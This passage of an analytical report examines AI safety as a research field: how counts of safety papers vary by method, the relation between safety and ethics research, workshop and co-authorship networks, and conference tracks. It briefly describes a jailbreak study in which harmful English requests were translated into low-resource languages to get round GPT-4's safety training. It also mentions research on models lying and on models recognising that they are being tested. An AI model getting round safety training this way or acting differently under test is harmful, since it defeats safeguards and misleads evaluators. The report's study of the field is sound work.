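Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own data and compared the labels. The labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage put only 27% in safety, with 32% in general machine learning, 31% in reliability and 10% in ethics. Much of the difference comes from papers on robustness, uncertainty and verification, which Roytburg and Miller count as safety. Two studies of "AI safety research" at leading conferences can therefore cover largely different papers.

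The narrower definition itself also accounts for some of the growth. Silva and Oduro count an attack on a narrow image classifier as reliability research, but an attack on a large language model as safety research. A group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would move into the safety class even if its research question stayed much the same. Large language models were rare in 2020, so that year's 34 papers are a very low base for comparison.

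Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts papers by keyword, shows slower growth. It tracks responsible AI papers at six conferences, all among Silva and Oduro's ten. Its "security and safety" category grew a little under fourfold, from 168 papers in 2020 to 641 in 2025, while Silva and Oduro's count grew 38-fold. Yet the six-year totals are almost the same, 2,106 and 2,182. The Stanford count is much higher at the start and much lower at the end, so neither definition is simply broader than the other. Responsible AI as a whole stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences. Both counts jump in 2024, when the Stanford category rose from 276 papers to 521. Since the methods have little in common, this is good evidence that the increase was real.

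Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, use an even wider definition. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the papers, they kept 383, excluding those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain.

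Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest type is noise and outliers, which includes classifiers that perform badly because some of their training data is mislabelled. Silva and Oduro would probably file most of these papers under reliability or general machine learning. The smallest type, undesirable behaviour, includes systems that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that equating it with existential risk excludes people who work on safety for other reasons. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus sidelines engineers who are already fixing brittle systems.

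Their evidence shows that a large body of such work exists. It is weaker support for the claim that AI safety consists mainly of this work, because "robust" was one of their three search terms, so the search was bound to return robustness papers.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later study by the same two researchers, selected papers partly by who wrote them. It added 1,397 papers from safety laboratories, other organizations and individual researchers, including papers from the NeurIPS ML Safety workshop, which brought the total to 1,780 safety papers. The study also included 1,770 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. The two totals are similar because of how the researchers collected the papers, and they do not indicate the relative size of the two fields.

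At the high end, the Emerging Technology Observatory's data page *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States. That is 21% of its worldwide total, so the total is about 56,000.

| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Highly capable systems; narrow-model robustness excluded | 2,182 |
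| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve venues, 2020–2025 | Robustness and explainability included | 2,874, plus 609 mixed |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords for security and safety | 2,106 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Two databases, to November 2023 | Any clear safety motive, including noisy data | 383 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The 383 above plus selected groups, to July 2025 | The same criteria | 1,780 |
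| ETO | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | A broad research category | About 56,000 |

The widest definition in the table does not give the largest count, because the counts also depend on how papers were found and how strictly they were screened. Readers can compare years within a row, but the differences between rows come mostly from method.

### The argument about race

Silva and Oduro also argue that AI safety cannot protect people while it leaves anti-Blackness unaddressed. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humans and defines Black and Indigenous people as outside that norm. Silva and Oduro think the boundary of AI safety works similarly, since it determines whether a group's suffering counts as a catastrophe or as bias.

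They give two further reasons. First, AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set none for racial discrimination (they name NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions). Frameworks influence which tests researchers build and which research gets funded, so an omission there can carry over into both. Second, they follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing much of the safety movement's thinking about intelligence to eugenics.

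Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from this argument, set out which results would contradict each one, and found that all three held. First, research on race did not spread through the machine learning conferences as safety research did, and 55% of the 254 papers focused on race appeared at the three small ethics conferences. Second, safety papers seldom used the kinds of evidence, such as audits and studies of participants, that researchers have used to document harm to Black communities. Third, the abstracts of only three of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

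Some of this follows from the definitions. Under the classification rules, most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics, so a paper on racism in a chatbot would rarely count as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer three measures that they consider independent of the class labels. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers are classified as safety. The other two, vocabulary and place of publication, are better evidence.

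The most persuasive examples of safety research framed as ethics are papers on safety measures that do harm. Several found that toxicity filters, detoxification methods or alignment training harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that treats ordinary dialect as abuse has failed as a safety measure on almost any definition of safety.

Only 11% of safety papers were coded as mentioning harms that AI does to people or social groups in society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The coding rules exclude catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content", so a paper about preventing mass deaths could count as mentioning no such harm.

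A reader could interpret these counts as a reasonable division of labour, in which ethics researchers study racism and safety researchers study other dangers. Silva and Oduro would object to this division because companies and governments increasingly act on what falls under "safety". Counting papers cannot resolve that disagreement, which is about values and institutions. It also doesn't test the claim about eugenics, which rests on Gebru and Torres's historical work.

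### New research or new labels

Silva and Oduro's method has a clear advantage over counting titles because the model applied the same definitions to every year. Using the word "safety" was neither sufficient nor necessary for a paper to enter the safety class, so a paper on jailbreaks could be included without it.

The model was given only each paper's title and abstract, so its judgments depended on how researchers presented their work. If two groups run the same experiment on how a network stores facts, and only one opens its abstract with the need to oversee powerful AI, that group's paper is more likely to pass the side-note test. Silva and Oduro observe that safety research became "more committed" as it grew, meaning that more of the candidate papers passed. This could be because researchers cared more about safety, or because they had learned to mention it in the first sentence.

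In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has a broader meaning in AI than in safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They say the term has expanded to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. Many of their examples of injustice as a safety concern come from governments and policy institutes, which may explain why they see bias entering the concept of safety while Silva and Oduro find little work on bias in conference papers. Silva and Oduro's definition also excludes most of that work.

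Some of the growth almost certainly reflects new research. More than a third of the safety papers are about red teaming or alignment training, and many of those concern chat models that did not exist in 2020. Interpretability is harder to judge because it has a long history outside safety, and only 2% of the interpretability papers in the safety class mention harm to people.

Distinguishing between the two explanations would require evidence beyond the abstract, such as the full text or the authors' earlier papers on the same method. The data also cannot show whether workshops contributed to the growth, which would require tracing papers from a workshop to a later main programme. Silva and Oduro plan to recode a sample using full texts and to add workshops and journals.

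## Which research communities the workshops brought together

Organizers of safety workshops often say they want to bring separate research communities together. According to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), a main goal of that year's ICLR workshop was to bring together people who worked on near-term and long-term safety. Its organizers listed fairness as a specification problem, alongside reward hacking. The TSRML organizers wanted to bring together six fields in 2022, and the organizers of a 2023 ICLR workshop on large models had a similar aim.

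Organizer and speaker lists suggest that the workshops did fairly well at bringing together researchers who study attacks and those who study alignment, but were less successful at including AI ethics researchers. Co-authorship records also show a divide between safety and ethics researchers, although it is less clear than the headline figures imply.

### Sorting organizers and speakers

The table covers seven meetings and groups people by the field in which they had done most of their research before the meeting. Students with few papers count under their research group's field. "Robustness" includes adversarial machine learning, "security" includes privacy, and "other" is the rest of machine learning, including interpretability and robotics. Each person counts once at every meeting they took part in, even if they had two roles there.

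| Meeting | People | Robustness | Alignment | Security | Language | AI ethics | Policy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, ICLR 2022 (organizers) | 12 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| TSRML, NeurIPS 2022 (organizers, speakers) | 14 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| *Machine Learning Safety*, NeurIPS 2022 (organizers, panel) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
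| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2023 (organizers, speakers, panel) | 23 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2024 (organizers, speakers, panel) | 21 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| San Diego Alignment Workshop, 2025 (committee) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Agents in the Wild*, ICLR 2026 (organizers) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting people this way takes judgement. Jacob Steinhardt is counted under alignment but has also worked on robustness, and Maarten Sap is counted under language but has studied racial bias in hate-speech detection. Moving one person has little effect on the total for robustness, which has 19 of the 91 places, but a larger effect on AI ethics, which has seven.

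Robustness researchers were the largest identifiable group at the two 2022 workshops with "socially responsible" in their titles. They had 12 of the 26 places, while AI ethics had one. That was Xueru Zhang, a fairness researcher who helped organize ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*. TSRML had nobody whose main field was AI ethics, although fairness and ethics were among the communities it set out to connect. Four of the six contributed talks on TSRML's schedule were about attacks or robustness, and none was about fairness. (The "bias" in one title is a type of model parameter.)

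A few people took part in several of the workshops. Dawn Song, a security researcher at UC Berkeley, helped organize ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* in 2021, the ICLR workshop of the same name in 2022, *Machine Learning Safety* later that year, and *Agents in the Wild* in 2026. Bo Li, who studies adversarial machine learning, helped organize the first two of these and TSRML. Five of TSRML's six organizers had worked on the ICLR workshop a few months earlier. ICLR (2022) also lists Aleksander Mądry as a speaker, and he later spoke at TSRML.

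The two NeurIPS workshops of 2022, TSRML and *Machine Learning Safety*, had closer ties than their calls for papers suggest. They had no organizers in common, according to NeurIPS, but Song had just worked with five of the TSRML team. Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh were two of the three panellists at *Machine Learning Safety* (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*, 2022), and Sadigh was also a TSRML speaker. *Machine Learning Safety* was motivated by existential risk, but people who studied attacks could join it without changing their subject because robustness was one of its four areas.

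Researchers who study adversarial attacks and those who study alignment continued to attend the same workshops. In 2024, an ICML workshop accepted a paper by Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion, who are known for work on adversarial attacks, and another by a team that included the alignment researchers Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. These were separate papers, so they don't show that the two groups worked together.

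The organizers of some workshops came from only a few institutions. Three of the five organizers of *Machine Learning Safety* were at UC Berkeley: Hendrycks and the two doctoral advisers he names in *ML Safety*, Song and Steinhardt. The other two were Nicholas Carlini, whom Hendrycks and colleagues list at Google, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. The eight organizers of Agents in the Wild at ICLR came from three universities, with four from UC Santa Cruz. Its speakers came from a wider range of institutions, and seven of the eight had a post outside a university, at organizations including Amazon, Scale AI, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety.

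### SoLaR, an attempt to join safety and ethics

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), which NeurIPS hosted in 2023 and 2024, is the clearest attempt to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. In Roytburg and Miller's summary of the dispute between the two communities, ethics researchers object that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on the harms AI already does, and engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. In the NeurIPS description of the 2024 workshop, the organizers said they wanted to promote collaboration between the two communities.

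The initiative came mostly from the safety side, and ethics researchers took part mainly as guests. Over the two years, alignment researchers filled eight of the 24 organizer places and AI ethics researchers filled one (Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft, in 2023). The 20 speakers, panellists and moderators included four people from ethics and one from alignment. Sorting people by their earlier field exaggerates the contrast a little, because Yoshua Bengio counts under other machine learning, although by 2024 he was well known for warning about catastrophic risks.

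According to NeurIPS, the 2023 speakers included Deborah Raji on evaluating real-world harms, Andy Zou on universal jailbreaks, and the economist Anton Korinek on economic disruption. The best paper, by Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, combined the concerns of both communities. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and GPT-4 gave usable help 79% of the time. Weak support for these languages had mainly affected their speakers, but the study showed that anyone with a translation tool could exploit that weakness to get around a model's safety training.

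Few of the other papers combined fairness with another subject in this way. One that did was *FairSISA*, which examined whether making a model forget some of its training data affects how fairly it treats different groups. Of at least 58 accepted papers, nine or more were mainly about bias, stereotypes or fairness. Others dealt with subjects such as lying in language models, watermarks, and whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

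At least one SoLaR paper listed by NeurIPS was a collaboration between communities. Its ten authors included Markus Anderljung, who works on AI policy, and Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for work on algorithmic bias. They had written it before the workshop met, so SoLaR gave them a place to present their work but did not create the collaboration.

Six of the 12 organizers returned in 2024, including all four from alignment but not Blodgett. All six newcomers came from language processing, although some had worked on ethical questions. Two of them, Yejin Choi and Liwei Jiang, had helped organize a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on AI, moral philosophy and moral psychology.

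That year's panel discussed whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable and general language models. SoLaR's programme lists the panellists as Bengio, Jeff Clune and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face. The communities disagreed on this question, so the panel was probably a better test of dialogue between them than a day of separate talks. Only one of the six contributed talks had fairness in its title. Another talk presented the study of image jailbreaks that also appeared at the red-teaming workshop the next day.

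In their 2024 call for papers, SoLaR's organizers set up a technical track and a sociotechnical track, each with its own reviewers. They told authors that the sociotechnical track would suit papers that fit FAccT or AIES, the main AI ethics conferences. Philosophers and lawyers therefore did not have to satisfy reviewers who expected experiments, but they and the technical researchers had less reason to read each other's work before they met. Because the tracks were divided by method, technical papers on bias and on alignment went to the same group of reviewers.

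The series then moved from NeurIPS to COLM, a conference on language modelling, where SoLaR (2025) met in Montreal on 10 October 2025. The workshop kept the separate reviewers, and its speakers again came from different areas. Yulia Tsvetkov discussed the safety and ethics of health agents, and David Duvenaud warned that states and institutions might seek power after artificial general intelligence arrives.

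Some collaboration seems to have lasted, mostly among the organizers and people close to them. Alan Chan and David Krueger, who helped organize both NeurIPS editions, presented a joint paper at the first. Choi was a speaker in 2023 and an organizer in 2024. The 2024 call cites *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda by Usman Anwar, Krueger, Choi, Korinek and many others. But none of the three AI ethics researchers from the 2023 edition had a listed role in 2024.

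### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

Some of the same people also met at events outside the official programmes. The *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) offered a day of discussion groups, short talks and one-to-one meetings near the convention centre. NeurIPS (2022) also lists a safety social that Krueger hosted with two others for people to meet authors whose papers they had read.

FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, runs a larger, invitation-only series called the Alignment Workshops and has held several alongside the big machine learning conferences. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 200 people in March, and nearly 200 attended the next one in Seoul on 6 July, alongside ICML.

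FAR.AI's account of the Seoul meeting, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes talks on subjects from the internal geometry of models to national regulation. In the opening panel, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton argued that AI developers should follow the aviation, nuclear and car industries, which never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. Alan Chan spoke about automating AI research. Stella Biderman, a SoLaR panellist in 2023, described removing dangerous knowledge from training data so that people who download a model cannot easily restore it. At least 24 people spoke: about ten from non-profits, nine from universities, four from companies and one from South Korea's AI safety institute.

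Open calls and invitations bring in different people. Anyone could submit a paper to SoLaR, and reviewers did not know who had written it. FAR.AI says it convenes "top" researchers, practitioners and policy experts, which leaves the choice to the organizers. They can invite government officials, rival companies and researchers from a neglected field, who might not answer a call for papers. But the guest list also depends on whom the organizers already know and respect. An open call can be biased too. TSRML invited work on six fields, but its organizers mostly chose talks on robustness.

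The workshops also have different rules on publicity. According to the event page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything is off the record unless a participant agrees otherwise or a speaker in the main room chooses to go on the record. This probably helps employees of competing companies speak freely. It also leaves outsiders with little evidence of what people discussed or whether they later worked together, whereas SoLaR published a list of papers and authors.

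FAR.AI's meetings have drawn more of SoLaR's safety researchers than of its ethics researchers. Bengio, Zou and Samuel Bowman spoke in San Diego, and Roger Grosse, a SoLaR panellist in 2023, was on the programme committee. None of the five ethics researchers from SoLaR's two NeurIPS editions is on San Diego's list of 32 recorded sessions. Two session titles mention privacy, but none mentions fairness or bias. The committee did include the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, so the organizers did not recruit only from alignment. Two other SoLaR participants, Mitchell and the 2023 panel moderator Sara Hooker, both contributed to EvalEval, a NeurIPS workshop on evaluating AI.

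### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between safety and ethics on a larger scale. Their 6,442 papers have 20,690 authors. They built a network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, linking two people if they had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of links join people from the same community, a measure called homophily:

homophily = links within a group ÷ all links

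Suppose three safety researchers have each written a paper with the other two, and three ethics researchers have done the same. One safety researcher has also written a paper with one ethics researcher. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those are between safety researchers, so homophily for safety alone is 75%.

A high figure could arise by luck, so Roytburg and Miller also used a shuffled-label test. In the example, this means keeping the seven links in place and reassigning the six labels at random. Of the 20 possible arrangements, two give 86% (the original and the one with the two labels swapped) and the other 18 give 43% or 29%, for an average of 40%. Two in 20 is weak evidence, because the example has only six people. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels of their much larger network 1,000 times, and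 fewer than 1% of the shuffles matched the real figure.

In the real network, homophily is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Together, the three figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 cross between the groups. If each group kept the same number of links but its members chose co-authors at random, about 49 would cross. Cross-field links are therefore about a third as common as they would be by chance.

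However, the labels make the groups look more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller say that the 83.1% consists of links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. By their definitions, a pure safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword, and vice versa. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, so homophily among these authors would be 100%. The calculation must have assigned authors with mixed records to one side or the other. Those authors make up 51% of the network, compared with 27% for pure safety and 22% for pure ethics.

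The field labels also depend partly on the co-authorship links, because a joint paper's keywords count towards both authors' labels and make them more alike. Some homophily would therefore appear even if researchers ignored field when choosing co-authors. Shuffling removes both this effect and any real preference, so the test can rule out chance but cannot separate the effect from the preference. A better test would label each pair of authors without using the papers they wrote together.

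### How much depends on a few people

According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. In the results, however, the figure is for authors, and the best-connected 5% of them lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist between any two random groups in this network, because a few prolific people connect most of the others.

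Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections as fragile. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. But it fell lower in both comparisons, to 47.5% with shuffled labels and to 18.3% in networks where each author kept the same number of links but had them reassigned at random. The homophily figure, which rose to 90.7% without the top 400, is better evidence that well-connected authors are important, because they seem to have more than their share of links across the divide.

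The distances between researchers suggest a modest gap:

| Pairs of authors | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were shuffled, 21.5% of the mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) would be connected within five steps, so the fields are further apart than chance predicts. Yet mixed pairs are slightly more likely to be connected than pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics research appears to be spread across many small groups rather than forming one closed community. At seven steps, mixed pairs do not differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a field.

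### Did the workshops fail to mix the communities?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data are poorly suited to testing whether years of workshops did much to remove those barriers. The data leave out papers from non-archival workshops such as SoLaR, as well as the main NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025. SoLaR first met in December 2023, so a collaboration that began there had little time to produce a conference paper that would count. The network also leaves out the 78% of authors with only one paper in the set, including many of the newcomers whom workshops are meant to attract.

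Roytburg and Miller also do not compare homophily before and after any workshop, because they combine the papers from 2020 to 2025 into one network. Their homophily figure of 83.1% could describe communities that were becoming more separate or had recently begun to mix.

People can also influence each other without writing a paper together. A safety researcher who hears Raji talk about real-world harms might change an evaluation and never contact her. SoLaR's best paper applied a problem familiar from research on linguistic inequality to jailbreaks, but a co-authorship network would show only that its three authors had worked together. Citations would capture some of this influence, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use them, partly because a citation may not show what an author took from a paper.

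The organizer and speaker lists give better reasons to doubt that the workshops mixed safety and ethics researchers much. Ethics researchers seldom organized the workshops, and most of those who spoke at SoLaR did not appear at the later meetings. By contrast, Song, Li and Zou took part in events with different labels over several years. Alignment and adversarial machine learning researchers also shared methods and technical problems, which probably helped them stay in contact.

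Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that would require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. SoLaR invited both groups but did not require joint papers, and it kept the reviewers separate, so its results are weak evidence of whether their proposal would work. To test SoLaR directly, researchers could follow its 2023 authors for several years and compare their new co-authors with those of similar researchers who did not take part.

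## How tracks, review criteria and submission rules set norms

AAAI announced a track on AI safety in 2022, renamed it for its next conference, and then replaced it with a track on alignment. ICLR groups safety with fairness and privacy in one subject area, while NeurIPS has no safety track. These categories and their rules are evidence of norms because authors learn from them what reviewers will look for and what conduct a conference expects. They are weaker evidence of what people do, since conferences publish few figures on compliance.

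### Three names for AAAI's track

On 11 July 2022, AAAI (2022) announced a special track on safe and robust AI for its 2023 conference. In the *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, the organizers warned of "catastrophic failures" in systems already used in fields such as medicine and robotics. The track covered safety in the engineering sense, as the SafeAI workshop did, and its topics included safe control, formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system has some property) and verification while a system runs. The three chairs worked at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

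The organizers reused most of that text a year later in AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI*. They added explainability, fairness, and problems specific to generative AI, such as hallucination and prompt injection, and two more chairs joined. They also gave authors four more keywords to choose from, but none was for fairness, and all 18 keywords still had the prefix "SRAI" from the track's old name.

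The 2025 track was a bigger change. Its chairs were all new: two from MIT, two from the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio. In AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, they invited work on superintelligence, governance, the participation of affected communities, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. They wanted these questions to rank "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The alignment track seems to have replaced the older one. AAAI (2025) lists only social impact and alignment as that year's special tracks in its proceedings, although the alignment call still mentions the old track in its rule on submission limits.

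AAAI (2025) kept the same topics and criteria for the 2026 conference. AAAI (2026) then rewrote the topics for 2027 and increased the keywords from 12 to 22. Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research replaced "superintelligence". The new topics also include how to oversee AI systems that do safety research and what happens to an evaluation when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

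### What the track accepted

The accepted papers changed along with the name. The table uses the titles listed in AAAI (2024), AAAI (2025) and AAAI (2026). The "robust" and "align" columns count any form of the word, and the language model column counts titles with "language model" or "LLM". The last column depends on a judgement about what each title means.

| Conference | Track | Papers | "Robust" | "Align" | Language models | Fairness or social bias |
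|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 109 | 19 (17%) | 2 (2%) | 9 (8%) | 9 (8%) |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | 66 | 3 (5%) | 19 (29%) | 20 (30%) | 2 (3%) |
| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | 106 | 8 (8%) | 40 (38%) | 50 (47%) | 4 (4%) |

Language models became more common throughout AI research in these years, so the new name explains only part of the shift. Some research groups also stayed with the track and continued closely related work after the conference renamed it. Matthias König and Holger Hoos published a paper in the 2024 track on choosing robust neural networks and, with Konstantin Kaulen, one in the 2025 alignment track on verifying neural networks. Xiaowei Huang and Xingyu Zhao also have papers in both.

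Fairness papers became rarer in the track after AAAI removed "responsible" from its name. Researchers could still submit fairness work to the main track or the social impact track, so the decline does not show that AAAI accepted less of it overall.

The number of alignment papers rose by 61% between 2025 and 2026. AAAI reviewed roughly 23,000 papers for its 2026 main track, nearly twice as many as for 2025 (AAAI, 2026). Without submission figures for the alignment track, it is impossible to tell whether it grew because of more submissions or a higher acceptance rate.

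### Criteria for an alignment paper

AAAI does not transfer papers between its alignment track and its main track, so authors have to choose one when they submit. Reviewers for the alignment track apply four criteria: whether the paper addresses a problem central to safe, secure and aligned AI, engages with existing literature, offers a new method or analysis, and has a good enough evaluation.

The criterion on literature is the most distinctive. AAAI asks, "Does the paper situate itself within the field of AI Alignment". Reviewers everywhere expect authors to discuss related work, but this criterion also specifies which field. An author who proves properties of neural networks and cites only other verification research could score poorly on it. The criterion may help researchers discover that another field has studied their problem under a different name. It may also keep out people who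 do good work on the problem but do not know the alignment literature.

Reviewers seem to have interpreted relevance loosely. The papers in the 2026 track include a benchmark for essay writing in Chinese, a study of how vision-language models perceive colour, and a method for diagnosing melanoma. Some of these papers may argue for their relevance in the text, but their titles suggest that the written criteria did not restrict the track to a small group of specialists.

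The broad call attracted some work that rarely appears in machine learning programmes. The 2025 track included a governance paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown on how more efficient computing spreads AI capabilities. The 2026 track had one on detecting attempts to evade rules on computing power and another on reporting incidents. Across the two years, several papers are about scalable oversight or using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, though no title contains "superintelligence".

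For 2027, AAAI added a fifth criterion, which gives credit for a rigorous measurement, dataset, benchmark or tool that other researchers can build on. It also covers whether any study with human participants is suitably designed. Only about 1% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro classified included a study of people, so this part of the criterion could encourage a kind of evidence the field has mostly lacked.

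### Subject areas at ICLR and NeurIPS

For its 2024 conference, ICLR listed "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability" as a topic. For the 2025 conference, authors could select "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" as an area on the submission form, and interpretability had its own area. The 2026 conference kept the same wording for the combined area. However, ICLR's public calls for papers for 2025 and 2027 do not mention alignment.

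The combined area covers very different work. In 2025 it included *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, on the training that makes language models refuse harmful requests. A 2026 submission described an attack on image compression. Because the area helps decide who reviews a paper, a fairness researcher may review a study of jailbreaks. This brings together researchers who seldom write papers together, but only as anonymous reviewers and authors. Unlike AAAI's track, the area has no published criteria of its own.

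Separating interpretability from safety also affects counts of papers by subject area. Interpretability was the largest subfield in Silva and Oduro's safety class, so a count based on ICLR's combined area would miss much of what they included.

NeurIPS divides its programme differently, mostly by kind of contribution. Its *2026 Conference* page links to separate calls for evaluations and datasets, position papers, competitions and creative AI, among others, but none for safety. Most of these calls are open to many subjects. A safety benchmark can go to the evaluations and datasets track, where reviewers will assess it as a benchmark.

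### Do workshops incubate tracks?

*Strengthening Subcommunities* (Peng, Forde and colleagues, 2022) proposes that conferences use workshops to develop new subjects and then adopt the successful ones. It argues that large conferences give reviewers the same form for every paper, although a theoretical result and a practical system need different tests. This hurts new kinds of work most, because reviewers from other fields judge novelty and importance by their own standards. A small community can set suitable criteria and hold its reviewers to them.

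Peng and colleagues propose that workshop chairs tell programme chairs which subjects are growing, and that programme chairs name those subjects in the next call for papers. Communities could also apply to run their own tracks, probably starting from successful workshops, or leave to found a separate conference. Peng and colleagues point out that research on AI fairness and on machine learning for healthcare began in workshops and later had its own conferences.

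Peng and colleagues also cite the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. The track's chairs said NeurIPS had previously accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets. This is good evidence that a track can admit neglected work, but Peng and colleagues do not trace the track to a workshop, so it does not support the first part of their argument. They accept that specialization has drawbacks, since fields that meet separately may stop borrowing each other's methods and may dismiss criticism from outsiders.

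AAAI added a safety track after hosting safety workshops. SafeAI had met there every year since 2019. For the 2021 edition, AAAI's workshop organizers welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected and offered to consider the earlier reviews, so the workshop could include safety research that the main programme had not accepted. SafeAI and a second AAAI workshop, on the robustness and assurance of AI systems, both met on 28 February 2022. The second workshop's organizers planned to discuss how robustness relates to security, fairness, privacy and explainability (RAISA (2021)). AAAI announced the safety track less than five months after the two workshops met.

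The workshops came before the track, which fits the incubation argument, but there is little evidence that they caused it. In the 2022 call, the organizers justified the track by citing the growing use of AI and the limitations of existing algorithms, and did not mention either workshop. They also left out parts of SafeAI's agenda, such as scalable oversight, which was in AAAI's SafeAI call for 2022 but joined the main programme's list of safety topics only with the alignment track. AAAI says it has "incubated numerous AI sub-disciplines and conferences", but that is a general statement about its history.

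SaTML is a better-documented example of a separate conference that grew out of workshops. Its founders had first gathered its community at workshops and other conferences.

NeurIPS still has no safety track, four years after its *Machine Learning Safety* workshop and two years after it hosted three related workshops in one December. This is only weak evidence against the idea that workshops lead to tracks, because NeurIPS has few tracks devoted to a single subject.

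Sometimes a submission category came before a workshop on the same topic. ICLR authors could select an area with "alignment" in its name months before ICLR's 2025 workshop on human-AI alignment. AAAI invited governance papers for its 2025 alignment track, and the *Technical AI Governance Research* workshop listed by Neu and Paquette met later, at ICML in July 2026. That workshop may in turn have influenced AAAI's 2027 call, which asks for technical tools for governance, such as audits, access controls and incident reporting.

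Workshops may well have helped establish safety as a subject, but conferences had other reasons to create categories for it. AAAI's organizers said they widened their track for 2024 because of the "explosion of interest" in generative AI.

### Rules for authors

Publishing research on attacks may help someone cause harm, a problem that most machine learning papers do not raise. Security conferences handle it differently from machine learning conferences.

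For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires all authors to read its code of ethics and acknowledge it when they submit. Every paper must include a statement about the authors' use of AI, but an ethics statement is optional. ICLR recommends an ethics statement for papers that raise concerns such as discrimination, privacy or "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". It can be up to a page long and does not count towards the page limit. Reviewers may raise possible violations of the code, and authors and reviewers can report them privately to the area chair.

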